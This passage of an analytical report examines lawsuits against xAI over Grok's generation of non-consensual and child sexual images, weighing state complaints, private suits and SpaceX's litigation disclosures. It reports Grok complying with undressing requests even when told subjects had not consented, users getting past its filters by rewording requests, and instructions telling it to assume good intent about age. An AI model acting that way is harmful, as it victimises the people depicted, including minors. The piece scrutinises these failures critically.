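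Oregon faces a different difficulty, because the companies could argue that "zero tolerance" expresses an attitude rather than a factual claim about a product. The state answers by listing ordinary protections that it says Grok lacked: adequate attempts to break the tool before release, adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of how users got around restrictions. Much will depend on what counts as "adequate", because xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it had filters before December.

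The penalty Virginia wants depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million account holders who saw one. Virginia has left the number of violations to be proved at trial.

Both states also allege a motive. Virginia's complaint says that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits" and removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". Its most useful evidence is a set of instructions for Grok that the companies published. These told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. In a tool that makes sexual images, this means that Grok makes the picture when a person's age is in doubt. There is also an innocent reason for such a rule, since a 19-year-old is a teenager and many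 people call adult women girls.

Some of the states' other claims go beyond their evidence. Harrison Dupré quotes Virginia's allegation that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM", but instructions to give users the benefit of the doubt do not show that anyone intended that result. The Record reports that the attorneys general said Grok's output victimised millions of people, but they cite an estimate of three million images, many of which may show the same person or someone invented.

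According to Oregon's complaint, reports to NCMEC from the two companies rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Abuse of Grok may well explain part of the increase, but xAI was also resubmitting old reports around then, and both companies were searching harder for illegal material than before.

### What a complaint can prove

A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. The City of Baltimore says at the start of its complaint that its allegations rest on "knowledge, the investigation of counsel, and information and belief". "Information and belief" means the plaintiff thinks something is true but cannot vouch for it directly. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would break the law, so a decision to let the case proceed does not establish that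 the allegations are true.

A Richmond court has already let a Virginia suit against TikTok under the same consumer-protection statute go ahead, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. The court held that Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, did not block the claims. The ruling is encouraging for Virginia, though another judge need not agree. The companies may also find Section 230 harder to use here, because xAI's own model made the pictures.

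Much of the states' evidence is second-hand, because both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, according to an Associated Press report carried by OPB. An allegation that appears in a newspaper and then in a lawsuit may still have only one source. Stronger evidence comes from the published instructions, X's public statements, SpaceX's filings and the figures that NCMEC gave to Congress. If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, which could confirm or refute what the anonymous employees told the Post.

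In its November statement, SpaceXSI accepted that "bad actors found ways to misuse Grok Imagine" but did not respond to the allegations about profit or about ignored warnings.

### The people suing xAI

Ashley St. Clair sued in New York on 15 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual contexts. She also says that xAI failed to take the images down after she asked it to, publicly and privately. If that is true, xAI would be responsible for that failure even if users were wholly to blame for making the pictures. It should be possible to check this allegation against the companies' records.

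Her case has since become a dispute over where it should be heard. In January, a judge refused her an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why she should not get one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms by suing in New York. In April she called this "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, 2026). In the latest reported ruling, in July, a New York judge refused to delay moving her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). The judge thought her request to the appeals court was unlikely to succeed, which is not a view on whether xAI wronged her.

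A proposed class action in San José is at a similar stage. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (2026) reports that the suit's central claim is that xAI abandoned the industry's standard safeguards. One plaintiff also alleges that X refused to take down a deepfake when she complained. The suit had four plaintiffs by about the start of August, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Three are X users who say Grok publicly posted altered pictures of them in the first days of January. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three had accepted its choice of court by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. The judge has let the plaintiffs keep using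 pseudonyms.

Three Tennessee teenagers began another class action in March (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The man who made the images didn't use Grok or X. The plaintiffs say he used another company's app, which relied on xAI's model (WPLN, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk’s xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Better filters on Grok might not have stopped him, so the case raises the separate question of which safeguards xAI built into the model itself or required from the businesses that used it.

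In July two more women joined the suit, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that, according to the amended complaint, the app in the Tennessee case relied on Stability AI's tools. The teenagers will probably have to show which company's model made which pictures. The five plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective product design and creating a public nuisance. They want money and more effective guardrails.

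One of the new plaintiffs makes the most serious factual allegation in any of these cases. She says that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photo of her, taken when she was about 11. xAI allegedly sent NCMEC a single report about her, in February 2026, without the images or his internet address. It allegedly did not provide the address even after officials asked several times. The allegation conflicts with xAI's April letter to Grassley, in which the company said that every report it sent in 2026 included an internet address. Records from xAI or NCMEC could show which account is right. xAI did not respond to NPR, which wrote the Michigan Public article.

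The plaintiff's lawyer also says police told her client that the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. That would support the claim that weak safeguards attracted abusers. But the account reached a reporter through the police, the plaintiff and her lawyer, and the stepfather has since died.

California has taken longer to act than Oregon or Virginia. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and then demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of non-consensual sexualised deepfakes, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026). When the other states sued in November, The Record mentioned California's investigation but no lawsuit. Bonta appears to have published no findings by early December.

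### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX had to describe these disputes when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report from April, quotes the company's warning that inquiries into such images could bring lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". SpaceX states the past loss of access as fact, presumably referring to the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, but the rest of the warning only describes what might happen.

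In May, WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses. WIRED wrote only that "some" of the money "could" relate to complaints about Grok.

Any share for Grok may be small, because the $530 million is the figure as of December 2025, when the craze had barely started and St. Clair had not yet sued. It may still include something for Grok, since accountants can allow for later events before they finalise a year's figures. But SpaceX had recast its accounts to include xAI and X for earlier periods, according to its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), so the sum could also cover older disputes at either business.

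By August the amount had dropped by a third to $354 million, which SpaceX described as losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The lawsuits over Grok were multiplying during that time, so the total can't be a simple measure of them. Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) lists privacy, patent and content-moderation disputes alongside those over deepfakes. SpaceX may have paid some claims or lowered its estimates.

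### How well each explanation fits the facts

Some users worked hard to get past Grok's filters, and people openly traded methods. In *The Verge*'s first test, Grok refused blunt requests but often accepted reworded ones. That fits the companies' explanation, but also the critics', because a safeguard is weak if rewording a request can defeat it.

The Reuters test is much harder for the companies to explain, because the reporters told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented, and it usually complied anyway. Rival chatbots refused, so a stricter design was clearly possible. xAI did tighten its filters, as it says, but the drop in nudification after January also suggests that it could have done so before the craze. The Canadian Commissioner held the companies responsible even though users choose the victims.

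The evidence for a commercial motive is more mixed. The "Spicy" mode, the companion instructions and the former employees' accounts are good evidence that xAI used sexual content to attract users. If the warnings at X happened as described, managers also knew that people could use the tools against children and celebrities. xAI had also foreseen such misuse in its privacy assessment, though it rated the risk as low. This is decent evidence that the companies accepted a danger they knew about, or should have known about. To prove its stronger claim, that the companies deliberately released a product that flooded X with CSAM, Virginia would need something like a message in which a manager rejected a filter because Grok would lose users, and no such message has become public.
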